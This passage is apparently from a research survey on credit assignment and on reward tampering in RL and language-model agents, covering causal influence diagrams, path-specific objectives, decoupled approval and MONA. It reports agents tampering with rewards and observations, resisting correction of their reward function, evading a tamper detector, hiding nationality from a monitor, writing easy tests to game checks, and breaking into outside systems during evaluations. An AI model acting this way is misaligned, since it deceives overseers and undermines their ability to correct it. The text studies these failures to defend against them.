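| What the agent acts on | Can developers restore it? | Evidence for credit |
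|---|---|---|
| Its own text | Yes, with stored results or consistent arithmetic | Direct comparison |
| Files and programs in a container | Usually, by copying the container or rerunning commands | Direct comparison |
| Saved web pages | Yes, but the alternative action may need a page nobody saved | Direct comparison where the pages exist |
| Live websites | Usually not | Random choices over many visits |
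| People | No | Random choices over many people, or simulated users |

On a live website, developers can sometimes repeat a request and accept a new random response. Under Chen and colleagues' condition, this adds no bias if the response has the same probabilities as before, given the recorded history. A page that shows random search results could meet this condition, but a shop would not if the first branch had bought the last item in stock.

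Asking a person again is a poor substitute for restoring the conversation to its earlier state, because the person remembers the first attempt. Developers can instead randomize the agent's choice across many people and compare the results, but this identifies only the average effect of a choice.

Simulated users can be reset, but the credit an agent gets depends on how realistic they are. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) reports that language models playing users can be too cooperative and too similar in style, which makes agents look more competent than they are. For example, if a simulated user always volunteers the missing details, an agent would get no credit for asking a clarifying question that it would need to ask real users.

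### What 42 papers address and report

Zhang reviewed the full text of 42 papers on credit assignment for language models and recorded which problems their methods were designed to address. Nineteen targeted limited replay, where researchers can't reproduce an intervention exactly. Thirty-two targeted weak local checks, where it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step was good. These counts don't show how common the problems are or whether the methods solve them.

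Two researchers independently classified the 42 papers, which were not a random sample. They agreed on 37 papers for limited replay and 36 for weak local checks. Agreement corrected for chance was lower for weak local checks, so that category was harder to apply consistently.

Forty papers compared their method with one that gives credit to whole episodes, and 39 tested what the credit method itself contributed. But only 19 fully matched the models, data and computing budgets in their comparisons. Ten repeated training to measure uncertainty, and 21 reported no uncertainty.

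Zhang proposes a reporting card, the CA-ID Card, with six fields. The table fills it in for C3:

| Field | What authors declare | C3 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit and comparison | What gets credit, and compared with what | One message, compared with other messages the agent might have written |
| State | What affects the outcome, and what was restored | The written record, which contains everything the agents read |
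| Source of the alternative outcome | A rerun, a match in the logs or a model's prediction | A rerun |
| Rest of the episode | Who continues, for how long, what scores the result and how noise is shared | The current team finishes with new random draws, and a check of the final answer scores it |
| Support and uncertainty | Whether the alternatives were possible, and how precise the estimate is | Alternatives come from the current policy, and repeated continuations measure the noise |
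| Use in training | How credit enters the update | As the advantage in PPO |

The third field would have cleared up a disagreement about C3. Zhang's survey describes C3 as using a language model to estimate what would have happened, whereas Chen and colleagues run each alternative to the end. Zhang treats reruns from a restored state as stronger causal evidence than a model's predictions, although predictions can still help training.

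The card also calls for evidence that could prove each claim wrong, such as a comparison between a low-compute estimate and exact replays of the same decisions. Independent authors have not yet tested the card, and Zhang warns that completing it doesn't guarantee that credit is identified.

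## Reward tampering as a causal effect of the agent's actions

An agent can cause a high reward by doing its task well or by rewriting the program that calculates the reward. A counterfactual comparison gives the agent credit in both cases. Everitt and colleagues used causal influence diagrams to work out when an agent has an incentive to tamper and how to design agents without that incentive.

### Reading a causal influence diagram

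A causal influence diagram has three kinds of node. Squares are the agent's decisions, diamonds are the rewards it tries to maximise, and circles are the other relevant variables. An arrow into a circle or diamond means one variable may directly affect another. A dotted arrow into a square means the agent knows that variable when it makes the decision. The arrows never form a loop.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a system that recommends posts and earns a reward for clicks. In the diagram, the choice of posts affects clicks by two routes. One is direct, because people click on what interests them. The other goes through people's opinions, which posts can change and which then affect what people click on.

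An instrumental control incentive is an agent's incentive to influence a variable because doing so changes its expected reward. Formally, there is such an incentive over a variable $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, some decision $d$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\bigl[U_{X_d} \mid o\bigr] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\bigl[U \mid o\bigr]$$

Here $U$ is the total reward and $o$ is what the agent knows when it decides. $U_{X_d}$ is the reward if $X$ took the value it would have had under decision $d$, while the agent's actual decision determined everything else. Suppose the best policy is to show an angry post, and 70 of 100 users click on it. If the same 100 users saw it but held the opinions a calm post would have left them with, only 50 would click. The two numbers differ, so the agent has an incentive to influence opinions.

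For problems with a single decision, the paper proves that a diagram allows such an incentive over $X$ only if a directed path runs from the decision through $X$ to a reward. The users' new opinions lie on such a path, but their original opinions don't, because they precede the system's decision.

To remove the incentive, developers could reward the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of users' original preferences. The system's posts could still change opinions, but the change would no longer affect its reward. This works only if the model's predictions exclude the effects of earlier posts.

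An incentive requires a path in the diagram, because effects can travel only along arrows, but a path doesn't guarantee an incentive. If people clicked equally often whatever their opinions, the diagram could still have an arrow from opinions to clicks, but the system would gain nothing by changing opinions. The diagram also can't show how strong an incentive is. Safety conclusions depend on missing arrows, so they are only as reliable as the evidence that those effects are absent.

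*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) lists later work that applies these diagrams and related models to honesty, deception and manipulation.

### Rocks, diamonds and two ways to tamper

Everitt and colleagues divide reward tampering into two kinds. An agent can tamper with the reward function, the program that turns information about the world into a reward, or with the feedback used to train that function. It can also tamper with the function's inputs, so that a correct program receives false information. For example, a self-driving car might exploit a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination.

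They illustrate the first kind with a small grid in which the agent should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. The observed reward at each step is

$$R_t = \theta_{\text{diamond}} \times (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \theta_{\text{rock}} \times (\text{rocks in the goal area})$$

The designers want $\theta_{\text{diamond}} = 1$ and $\theta_{\text{rock}} = -1$, but the program starts with the wrong values and rewards rocks instead of diamonds. If the agent visits the user's square, the user corrects both values. Two other squares each switch one of the values between −1 and 1 when the agent steps on them.

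An agent that maximises observed reward will set both values to 1 and collect everything. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, it receives a reward of 3 per step, while the intended reward is −1. Its diagram contains a path the designers want, action → state → reward, and an unwanted one, action → reward function → reward.

The distinction between these routes depends on which squares the designers label as part of the reward function. Without those labels, the grid is an ordinary puzzle whose best solution includes stepping on certain squares. A credit method that receives only states, actions and rewards therefore cannot detect tampering.

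In a second version of the grid, the agent and the reward function both see only four squares near the agent. The agent can add fake diamonds to this view, like sticking pictures to a camera lens. It gets the highest observed reward by covering the view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area. The one deterrent is that an agent that fakes its own view may lose information it needs. A separate camera for the reward function would remove that deterrent.

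### Removing the incentive to tamper

One defence is to isolate or encrypt the reward program, but Everitt and colleagues expect a sufficiently capable agent to find a way around most such barriers. Their design principles instead change what the agent tries to maximise:

| Design principle | What scores the agent's plans | Arrow removed | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current-reward-function optimisation | The reward function in use now | Future reward function → reward | The function has no direct effect on the world and scores only the state of the world |
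| Direct learning | The intended function, which the agent has to infer | User feedback → reward | The agent has a correct model of how feedback reflects the user's wishes |
| Counterfactual reward function | The function that would exist if a fixed, safe policy had been acting | Actual reward function → reward | The agent can predict how users would have updated the function |
| History-based rewards | A function of every action and observation so far | None | Some fixed policy reliably does the task, and someone can write a function that recognises success |
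| Belief-based rewards | A function of the agent's beliefs about the world | Observation → reward | The function interprets the beliefs correctly, and observations sometimes reveal progress |

With current-reward-function optimisation, an agent planning at step $k$ maximises $\sum_t R(S_t; \Theta_k)$ instead of $\sum_t R(S_t; \Theta_t)$, where $S_t$ is the state and $\Theta_t$ is the reward function at step $t$. The agent gains nothing by switching the reward parameter $\theta_{\text{rock}}$, because it evaluates its plans with the old value.

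But a new reward function would also change the agent's later actions, which affect the states that the current function scores. An agent that takes this into account has a reason to protect its current function, even from correction. In the grid, it avoids the user and collects rocks. The remedy is to make the agent plan as if it would always follow its current function, which removes the arrow from future reward functions to its later actions. This agent doesn't avoid the user, so the user corrects the function and the agent then collects diamonds.

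The assumptions in the table can fail in practice. For instance, if other agents could read an agent's reward function, the agent might rewrite the function to convince them that it would cooperate. This would violate the assumption that the reward function has no direct effect on the world.

Direct learning and the counterfactual reward function are both forms of uninfluenceable reward learning, which aims to stop the agent from changing what it learns to value. In direct learning, feedback helps the agent only by informing its later decisions, so in the grid it visits the user as soon as possible. However, nobody observes the intended reward, so designers must specify how feedback relates to it. If they get this wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction. It may also seek information in harmful ways, such as interrogating the user.

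The counterfactual version reasons about the reward function in the way that earlier methods reasoned about credit. The agent works out how the user would have updated the function if a safe policy had been acting, then uses that updated function to score what it actually does. In the grid, the safe policy walks to the user and stays there, so the updated function rewards diamonds. The drawback is that the agent may ignore a real correction if the user would not have made it under the safe policy.

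The last two principles deal with false inputs. A history-based reward function has a record of the agent adding the fake diamonds, so it can withhold reward for them. Everitt and colleagues proved that a suitable function exists by constructing one that rewards the agent only for following a single successful policy. They acknowledge that programming that policy directly would usually be easier.

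A belief-based reward function depends on whether the agent believes there is a diamond in the goal area. An agent that put a picture over its camera could still know that no diamond was there. It might instead gain reward by corrupting the predictive model that produces its beliefs, so to prevent this it also has to plan with its current model. Everitt and colleagues show how to combine belief-based rewards with current-reward-function optimisation to address both kinds of tampering.

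These are theoretical results about agents' incentives, and they don't help designers write a good reward function. An agent that follows all the principles can still exploit a badly written reward function.

### Why exact credit reinforces tampering

The credit methods in earlier sections do not remove any of these arrows, because they start from the observed reward and estimate which actions caused it.

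Suppose an episode has ten steps, and each step of work earns a reward of 1. The agent can instead spend a step altering the reward program. That step earns nothing, but every later step then earns 10, whether or not the agent works.

| Behaviour | Observed return | Intended return |
|---|---|---|
| Work for all ten steps | 10 | 10 |
| Alter the reward first, then work | 90 | 9 |
| Alter the reward first, then do nothing | 90 | 0 |

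Compared with working, altering the reward in the first step has a credit of 90 − 10 = +80 under the observed reward. Under the intended reward, its credit is −1 if the agent works afterwards and −10 if it stops working. A perfect replay would correctly give +80 for the observed reward, because the alteration did raise it by that much.

Dividing the credit differently doesn't stop tampering from being rewarded. If the agent alters the reward and then works, Shapley values with idleness as the reference action assign 85.5 to the alteration and 0.5 to each of the nine steps of work. Li and colleagues' theorem that Shapley credit preserves the best policy doesn't help either, because tampering is the best policy here.

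Exact credit also makes what the agent learns more precise. When an agent tampers with its reward and then works on the task, GRPO reinforces both. Replaying any step after the tampering would show that the work made no difference to the reward, so exact credit would reinforce only the tampering and give the agent no reason to keep working afterward.

In this example, tampering increases the total reward at any step except the last. Even at the ninth step, it raises the total from 10 to 18. A method that considered only the immediate reward would give the alteration a credit of −1, but with a discount factor above about 0.1, altering the reward first yields a higher discounted return than working. An agent short-sighted enough to leave the reward alone would also miss honest actions with delayed benefits, such as picking up the key in the Key-to-Door tasks.

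Developers could instead score each episode with a protected copy of the original reward program. Tampering would then return 9 or 0 instead of 90, and every credit method would discourage it. The idea is the same as in current-reward-function optimisation. It works only if the agent can't reach the copy or falsify its inputs.

### Does less noise make tampering easier to learn?

*ContextPilot* (2026) averages several continuations from the same point in an episode, which gives a less noisy estimate of the same expected reward. If tampering raises the expected reward, the estimate will include that increase.

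How much this matters depends on how much tampering raises the return. Suppose GRPO compares five attempts at the ten-step task, and only one of them alters the reward. The returns are 10, 10, 10, 10 and 90, with a mean of 26 and a standard deviation of 32. The tampering attempt gets a credit of +2 and each of the others gets −0.5. The agent would quickly learn to tamper under ordinary training, even without noise reduction.

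When tampering yields only a small gain, however, noise reduction should help the agent learn it faster, just as it would for an honest action of equal value. For example, if tampering added only 1 to a return whose luck had a standard deviation of 10, noise reduction could save hundreds of trials. This is an inference from the mathematics, not an experimental result.

Noise reduction doesn't by itself make an agent try tampering more often. If the agent alters the reward once in 10,000 episodes, it may take longer to find the opportunity than to learn its value. Replay can make tampering come up more often, because it tries alternative actions. If a replay replaced honest work with the alteration, the honest action would get a credit of −80, and training would discourage it even though the agent hadn't tampered in the original episode.

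### When causal credit helps

Causal credit helps when tampering didn't affect the reward. Suppose an agent repairs a program and also edits a test file, but the edit doesn't affect the result. If the repair succeeds, ordinary training reinforces the edit too, while a counterfactual comparison gives it zero credit.

These accidents cancel out on average, but they can still distort individual updates. Suppose a group contains five attempts, each with an independent 50% chance of success, and one of them includes the useless edit. Training makes the edit more likely in 47% of such groups and less likely in another 47%. In the remaining 6%, all five attempts have the same result and nothing changes. Exact causal credit would never make the edit more or less likely. This could keep an agent from acquiring, by chance, a habit that later became useful for cheating.

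Accurate credit can also help developers find tampering. A credit of +80 would stand out in a task where no honest step can add more than 1. Tampering would be much harder to spot in a pass-or-fail task, because a correct repair and a successful cheat can each earn at most 1.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, presents fine-grained credit assignment as a way to make rewards harder to exploit. But many of the methods it describes add new rewards for individual passages or words, which can give the agent more information about what people want. Causal credit only divides up the existing reward, so the success of these methods is not evidence that causal credit would reduce tampering.

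Adding local rewards can create new problems. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) reports an experiment in which video-editing agents received a score for the quality of each turn as well as a reward for the final result. After 30 updates, the turn scores kept rising while the reward for the result fell. The agents kept gathering evidence and ran out of turns in 44.1% of attempts, compared with 0.3% when only the result was rewarded. Phasing out the turn scores between updates 20 and 30 reduced the problem. The added reward caused the failure, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when a method only removes noise.

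### Evidence from small test worlds

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested whether more detailed credit changes what agents learn to exploit. They converted AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments from 2017, into text. In several of these environments, the agent receives an observed reward, and the researchers separately measure the intended reward, which they call the hidden reward.

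In one task, the agent is supposed to water tomatoes, but it can tamper with the reward's inputs by altering its observations so that all the tomatoes appear watered. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.3 in observed reward and 3.4 in intended reward. Çağatan and Zhao did not train any agents on this task, so their results don't show whether training would increase tampering.

They did train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on two tasks where an agent can exploit the reward without altering it. In Absent Supervisor, a short route leads through a forbidden square, and the agent gets a penalty for using it only when a supervisor is present. In Boat Race, the agent earns points for crossing arrows in the right direction. It is supposed to complete laps, but it can step back and forth over one arrow instead. The table gives approximate results after training:

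| Task and model | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor, 7B (two of three runs) | 25 | 10 |
| Absent Supervisor, 14B | 40 | 25 |
| Boat Race, 7B and 14B | 22 | 0 |

Before training, these models scored poorly on both measures and showed no such gap. To test the effect of better credit assignment, Çağatan and Zhao replaced GRPO with GiGPO, which also compares different actions taken from the same state. This made no difference in Absent Supervisor or in Island Navigation, where smaller models learned to walk into water, apparently mistaking it for the goal.

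Çağatan and Zhao blame a lack of exploration. The models find a rewarding shortcut early and never try the intended behaviour, so a finer comparison has no examples of it to compare with the shortcut. This explains Island Navigation well, because the observed and intended rewards there are the same and reaching the goal gives a higher reward than the shortcut.

It is less convincing for the other two tasks. In Absent Supervisor, the safe route is longer, so it earns less observed reward than the shortcut when the supervisor is absent. An agent that had tried both routes would still learn to take the shortcut then. The 14B model had probably found the safe route and used it only under supervision, because its observed reward was close to the maximum of about 40, which would be hard to reach without avoiding the penalty when the supervisor was present. However, the researchers had to stop this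 run before training had fully settled.

The Boat Race scores support the same conclusion. A larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps without training and earned 24 in observed reward and 48 in intended reward. The trained models earned about 22 in observed reward by stepping back and forth. Even a perfect credit method would therefore have favoured laps only slightly.

*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) came closer to testing tampering during training. Its agents learned to solve a larger version of the DoorKey grid with the help of an extra reward. Adding a free reset action that let them tamper with that reward cut successful runs from 20 out of 20 to 4 out of 20. On average, the agents with the reset action also learned less than agents trained on the task reward alone, though that comparison used different random seeds.

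It is unclear whether the agents learned to tamper. Late in training, they chose the reset on 7.9% of steps, while an agent choosing at random would have done so on 14.3%. The paper labels the behaviour "wireheading-like" but calls its criterion weak. The experiment also didn't compare ways of assigning credit.

### Cheating that training rewarded

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into outside systems during a cybersecurity evaluation, largely to find solutions to their tasks. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that agents also changed evaluation settings on July 19, again during an evaluation.

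These episodes happened after training, but OpenAI also searched its training records for the origins of the behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the hidden library, copied the answer and received a reward, which reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident.

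If the agent could not have matched the library on its own, gaining access caused the reward, and an accurate credit method would have reinforced that step specifically. OpenAI says it has patched most of the reward hacks it has observed. Patching a hack removes the reward for cheating, which better credit assignment cannot do.

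## Rewarding only permitted causal paths

Developers can change which effects of an action earn credit instead of patching each hack. An agent that breaks into a hidden library causes its own high score, but a training method can exclude the part of the score that came through the break-in. Developers then have to decide in advance which parts of the world the agent may use to get reward.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) turned this idea into a general training objective. The paper divides the state of the world into robust state, which the agent may use freely, and delicate state, which is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate influence. People's political beliefs are an example of delicate state, because a company would struggle to specify which beliefs its recommendation system should encourage, and a system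 that earned reward by changing them could do a lot of damage.

The paper gives several reasons why a reward may be hard to write. There may be no ethical way to rank the outcomes, or designers may be unable to describe the ranking they want. The law may forbid influencing something, such as a share's market price. A reward may also be impossible to enforce. If the delicate state is the reward program itself, an altered program may no longer penalize the agent for altering it.

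Leaving beliefs out of the reward formula doesn't solve the problem, because beliefs affect clicks and clicks earn reward.

### Splitting credit by route

A path-specific effect is the part of a causal effect that travels along chosen routes in a causal graph. Let $a$ be the agent's action, $\bar a$ a reference action and $Z$ the delicate state. $Z_{\bar a}$ stands for the values the delicate state would have had after the reference action, with the same noise. The path-specific objective is

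$$U_{\pi,\,a,\,Z_{\bar a}}(\epsilon)$$

where $U$ is the return, $\pi$ is the policy that chooses later actions and $\epsilon$ is the noise in the episode. In words, it is the return that action $a$ would have brought if the delicate state had developed as it would have after $\bar a$.

Subtracting the return from the reference action gives a credit. Writing $U(a, Z)$ for short, the ordinary counterfactual credit is the sum of a permitted part and a withheld part:

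$$\underbrace{U(a, Z_a) - U(\bar a, Z_{\bar a})}_{\text{full credit}} = \underbrace{U(a, Z_{\bar a}) - U(\bar a, Z_{\bar a})}_{\text{permitted}} + \underbrace{U(a, Z_a) - U(a, Z_{\bar a})}_{\text{withheld}}$$

In the earlier example, 70 of 100 users clicked on an angry post, but only 50 would have clicked on it if they had held the opinions they would have had after seeing a calm post. If 55 users would have clicked on the calm post, the angry post's full credit is 70 − 55 = +15. The permitted part is 50 − 55 = −5, and the remaining +20 comes from changing people's opinions. Ordinary training would therefore favour the angry post, but path-specific training would favour the calm one because it counts only the permitted part.

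This removes the agent's instrumental control incentive over opinions. It doesn't make the agent try to keep opinions constant, as a penalty for changing them would.

To use the objective, designers need an estimate of how the delicate state would have developed. The most principled choice is to simulate a trusted reference policy. Designers can also use a simple rule for how the state usually changes, or hold it at its present value. Current-reward-function optimisation takes the last approach, with the reward function as the delicate state. The estimate must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly, or the agent will again have an incentive to influence the delicate state.

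### Pushing a person into a river

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt illustrate the objective with an agent whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gets it there late, for a reward of 1. The short path would earn 10, but a person is blocking it. The agent can push the person into the river, which earns nothing in itself but clears the short path.

The person's position is the delicate state. The table compares the actual reward with the reward when the calculation holds the person in place:

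| Plan | Actual reward | Reward with the person's position held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Push the person, then take the short path | 10 | 0 |

An ordinary agent pushes the person, but an agent trained on the path-specific objective takes the long path because the short one is useless as long as the person is there.

If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. In a test of this behavior, the agent had a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, so it sometimes pushed the person by accident. Its average reward was 1.43 because it took the short path after these accidents. When each push carried a penalty of 11, which the agent never saw in training, its average reward was 0.9, compared with −1 for the ordinary agent.

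In a problem this simple, designers could just penalise pushing, as the paper acknowledges. The objective is meant for cases where they can't write such a penalty.

### Recommendations and drifting tastes

The second experiment used a simulation of content recommendation that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built in 2020. It had 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Neural networks predicted what each user would click on and received a reward of 1 for each click. Users who clicked became more loyal and visited more often. Users also became more interested in the topics they were shown.

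Every ten steps, the simulation replaced the worst-scoring networks with copies of the best. This created an incentive to manipulate users, since a network whose users had become more predictable would score better and get copied. The researchers treated preferences as delicate and loyalty as robust, because they considered it fair to win loyalty through good service. They then calculated the selection scores as if preferences had followed a reference course.

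The experiments used three reference courses: preferences as they were at the start, preferences after random recommendations, and preferences that shifted slightly towards each user's favourite topic. Over 100 random seeds, all three reduced preference drift by similar amounts compared with ordinary selection, and the one based on random recommendations did slightly better. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty changed about as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer.

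An earlier remedy moved the networks to different groups of users at every step, but it worked less well. At first it slowed learning, and therefore the drift. But it eventually made the networks more accurate, and preferences then drifted further.

Preferences drifted even when recommendations were random. In this simulation, showing people any topic makes them like it more, and an accurate system shows them the same topics repeatedly. Removing the incentive therefore eliminated only part of the drift.

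### Why side effects remain

The objective makes an agent safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that an agent with no incentive to influence the state is unlikely to harm it by accident. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but survives being fumbled with or even used as a mallet. The simulated users' preferences were not stable.

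Stability is much harder to prove than instability, which a single example can show. The researchers think stability may be a reasonable assumption for a reward program that developers can isolate, or for political preferences, which already withstand pressure from many directions. But they say the assumption could fail if the content a user finds most interesting also happens to radicalise them, because an honest attempt to interest the user would then do the same harm as manipulation.

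The objective can also cancel useful penalties. Suppose a third route to the ice cream earns 2 but knocks the person into the river. A designer might add a penalty of 11 whenever the person is in the water. But the objective holds the person's position fixed, so the penalty would never apply to the third route, and the agent would take it. Designers who can measure some of the harm to a delicate state therefore need to count that harm separately.

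### Why experiments usually can't measure the permitted part

Randomised experiments can measure a path-specific effect within a single step, provided the noise in different variables is independent, but they usually can't do so over several steps. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt draw on a 2005 theorem by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl for this result. The difficulty arises when something the agent affects lies on both a permitted path and a forbidden one.

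For example, suppose a streaming service recommends series A or series B, and half of its users watch whichever one it recommends. Watching either series gives them a taste for drama. The service gets a reward of 1 for each user who watches and has the taste. Taste is the delicate state, and recommending A is the reference action.

To find the permitted value of recommending B, we need to know whether a user would watch B and also what taste the same user would have had after a recommendation of A. The answer depends on which users watch which series:

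| World | Average earnings from recommending B | Same, with taste as it would be after A |
|---|---|---|
| The same users would watch either series | ½ | ½ |
| Half would watch only A, and the other half only B | ½ | 0 |
| Watching A and watching B are independent | ½ | ¼ |

Recommending A also earns ½ in every world. No user can receive only A and only B at the same moment, so experiments that make one recommendation to each user can't distinguish these worlds.

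The worlds with hidden coins raised a similar problem, but their average credit was the same, whereas here it differs between worlds. If a third series earned 0.3 entirely by permitted routes, it would be worse than B in the first world and better in the other two. More data of the same kind would not show which series to recommend.

In a simulator, developers can save the noise and calculate both outcomes for the same user. Outside a simulator, they need further assumptions or an approximation. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt argue that even an inaccurate approximation removes the incentive to manipulate people, as long as the reference values don't depend on the agent's action. Errors could still make the agent worse at its task.

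### Decoupled approval

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, found a way to block one forbidden route without a causal model. Their method prevents an action from influencing its own score. A supervisor gives approval, a score for how good an action would be in the long run, and the agent tries to maximise only the approval for its next action. Each step works as follows:

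1. The agent draws two actions independently from its policy.
2. It carries out the first.
3. The supervisor scores the second, called the query.
4. Training makes the query more or less likely according to that score.

In the paper's simplest example, the supervisor gives one action an approval of 1. The other action deserves 0 but tampers with the record, adding 10 to whatever score arrives next. If the agent currently chooses each action half the time, the average recorded scores are:

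| Action | True approval | Score when the supervisor rates the action carried out | Score with decoupled approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 1 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| Tamper | 0 | 10 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

Under decoupling, the agent still corrupts scores while it tampers, but the corruption raises the scores of both actions equally, so work keeps its true lead of 1. Uesato and colleagues proved that the corruption then cancels out of the average update, just as luck does.

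The policy-gradient version preferred the right action more than 80% of the time in 95 of 100 runs of this example, and in none without decoupling. A version based on Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, succeeded in 98 runs with a correction for how often each query came up, and in 15 without it. The correction matters because the query and the action are correlated over a whole training run. They are independent under any one policy, but both become more likely to be tampering when the policy shifts toward tampering.

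### Tampering with blocks

Uesato and colleagues also tested the method in a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples. The world stored each score as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push or throw. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the recorded score was ever wrong by more than 10:

| Method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
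| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action carried out, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval of the action carried out, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Ordinary, with rewards the agent can't corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from using approval and considering one step at a time. An agent trained this way had no reason to look for the blocks, but it threw them when it came across them. Decoupling then reduced tampering to 6% with the policy gradient. The agent whose rewards could not be tampered with disturbed the blocks just as often, so the remaining cases were probably accidents.

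The detector caught every case of tampering by an ordinary agent trained without it. But when the researchers penalised an agent for being caught, the agent learned to move each block a little at a time. Detection ended an episode, and this agent tampered without being detected in 46% of episodes.

These results are averages over two runs for most methods. The approval scores came from a network trained on the true rewards, so the experiment doesn't show whether people could give such accurate scores. With decoupling, people would have to judge actions whose consequences they never see.

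The proof requires that tampering change the scores of all queries by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real situations, because some actions might raise only their own scores. Suppose tampering adds 10 to the score only when the query is also about tampering. If the agent tampers with probability $p$, a query about tampering gets an average score of $10p$, compared with 1 for work, so training favours work only while $p$ is below 0.1. The researchers suspect that decoupling can still protect an agent that rarely takes such actions, as in this example, but leave the proof to future work.

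### MONA: credit that stops after one step

Making an agent short-sighted removes its reason to tamper for later gain, but the agent then also misses honest actions with delayed benefits. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, addressed this by adding an overseer's forecast to the immediate reward. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Its agent chooses

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a \bigl[\,r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a)\,\bigr]$$

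where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Rewards that arrive after the next step never count towards the action's credit.

If the overseer in the Key-to-Door task gives an approval of 0.9 for picking up the key, the agent learns to pick it up, although it gets no credit for the reward behind the door. In the ten-step tampering example, the inflated rewards that follow the alteration don't count under MONA. If the overseer sees no value in the alteration, the agent earns 0 for making it, while a step of work earns at least 1.

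MONA targets multi-step reward hacks, which need at least two steps to work. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues used a causal influence diagram to prove that a MONA agent has no instrumental control incentive over later states or rewards. The agent still has an incentive to influence its immediate reward and the overseer's approval.

### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

The MONA paper compares MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. Both methods received the same feedback at each step, so the only difference was whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

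In the first setting, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A second model scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to write simple tests that a poor program could pass. Its observed reward was higher than MONA's, but its programs did worse on a separate set of high-quality tests. The MONA agents also tried this during training but didn't learn it, because writing easy tests earned no credit for the program's later success.

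In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then used only the summary to accept or reject it. In the biased, made-up data, nationality always predicted the correct answer, and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary.

Ordinary training taught the agent to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. It described one applicant's finances more negatively when the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English". The monitor almost never detected this. The agent trained with MONA reached roughly the best score possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality didn't affect its performance.

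In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward. The agent still hid the information, so the penalty was not the cause. The researchers suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training began.

The third setting was a grid where the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it saw a box fall in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push in both. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the final rates from the original team's released data for neural-network agents:

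| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Pushes in one box as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |

Heath reran a simpler version of the experiment that doesn't use neural networks, but did not repeat the full training behind these figures.

The MONA paper also describes a fourth setting, where two agents could collude in a series of auctions. Ordinary training never produced stable collusion, so there was no stable collusion for MONA to prevent.

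### What withholding credit costs

Picking up the key contributes to opening the door, but MONA discards that evidence by design. A MONA agent therefore never receives accurate causal credit, which would reveal the value of an action that the overseer had underestimated. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. MONA would be unlikely to teach such a move, because no human overseer would have approved it.

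How much this reduces performance depends on the overseer's forecasts. If the overseer knows exactly what return the best policy would get after each action, MONA finds the best policy. If the forecasts are instead the returns an expert would get by taking over after each action, the agent does at least as well as the expert. It can do better because it compares all the available actions before the imagined expert takes over. But an overseer who misjudges a good plan will steer the agent away from it.

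Suppose the overseer knows that a familiar plan earns 0.6. A surprising plan earns an observed reward of 0.9, but the overseer expects only 0.5. MONA's agent chooses the familiar plan, while ordinary training favours the surprising one. MONA's choice yields 0.3 less if the surprising plan is really worth 0.9, and 0.6 more if that plan is a hack with no real value. Ordinary training is therefore better on average only if more than two thirds of such surprising plans are legitimate. If a hack's real value were −9 instead of zero, about 97% would have to be legitimate.

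Developers can compromise by counting rewards over a few steps instead of one. In the camera task, this helped the agent when the overseer's forecasts were noisy, but the agent became more likely to block the camera as the number of steps increased.

In 2025, the researchers advised against using MONA on current systems, arguing that developers could still detect and patch most hacks. OpenAI's account of its July 2026 break-ins weakens that argument, because cheating had earned rewards in the training runs that contributed to them.

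### Keeping outcomes out of the forecast

MONA's protection depends on where the approval comes from. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues describe six ways to produce it, roughly from safest to least safe:

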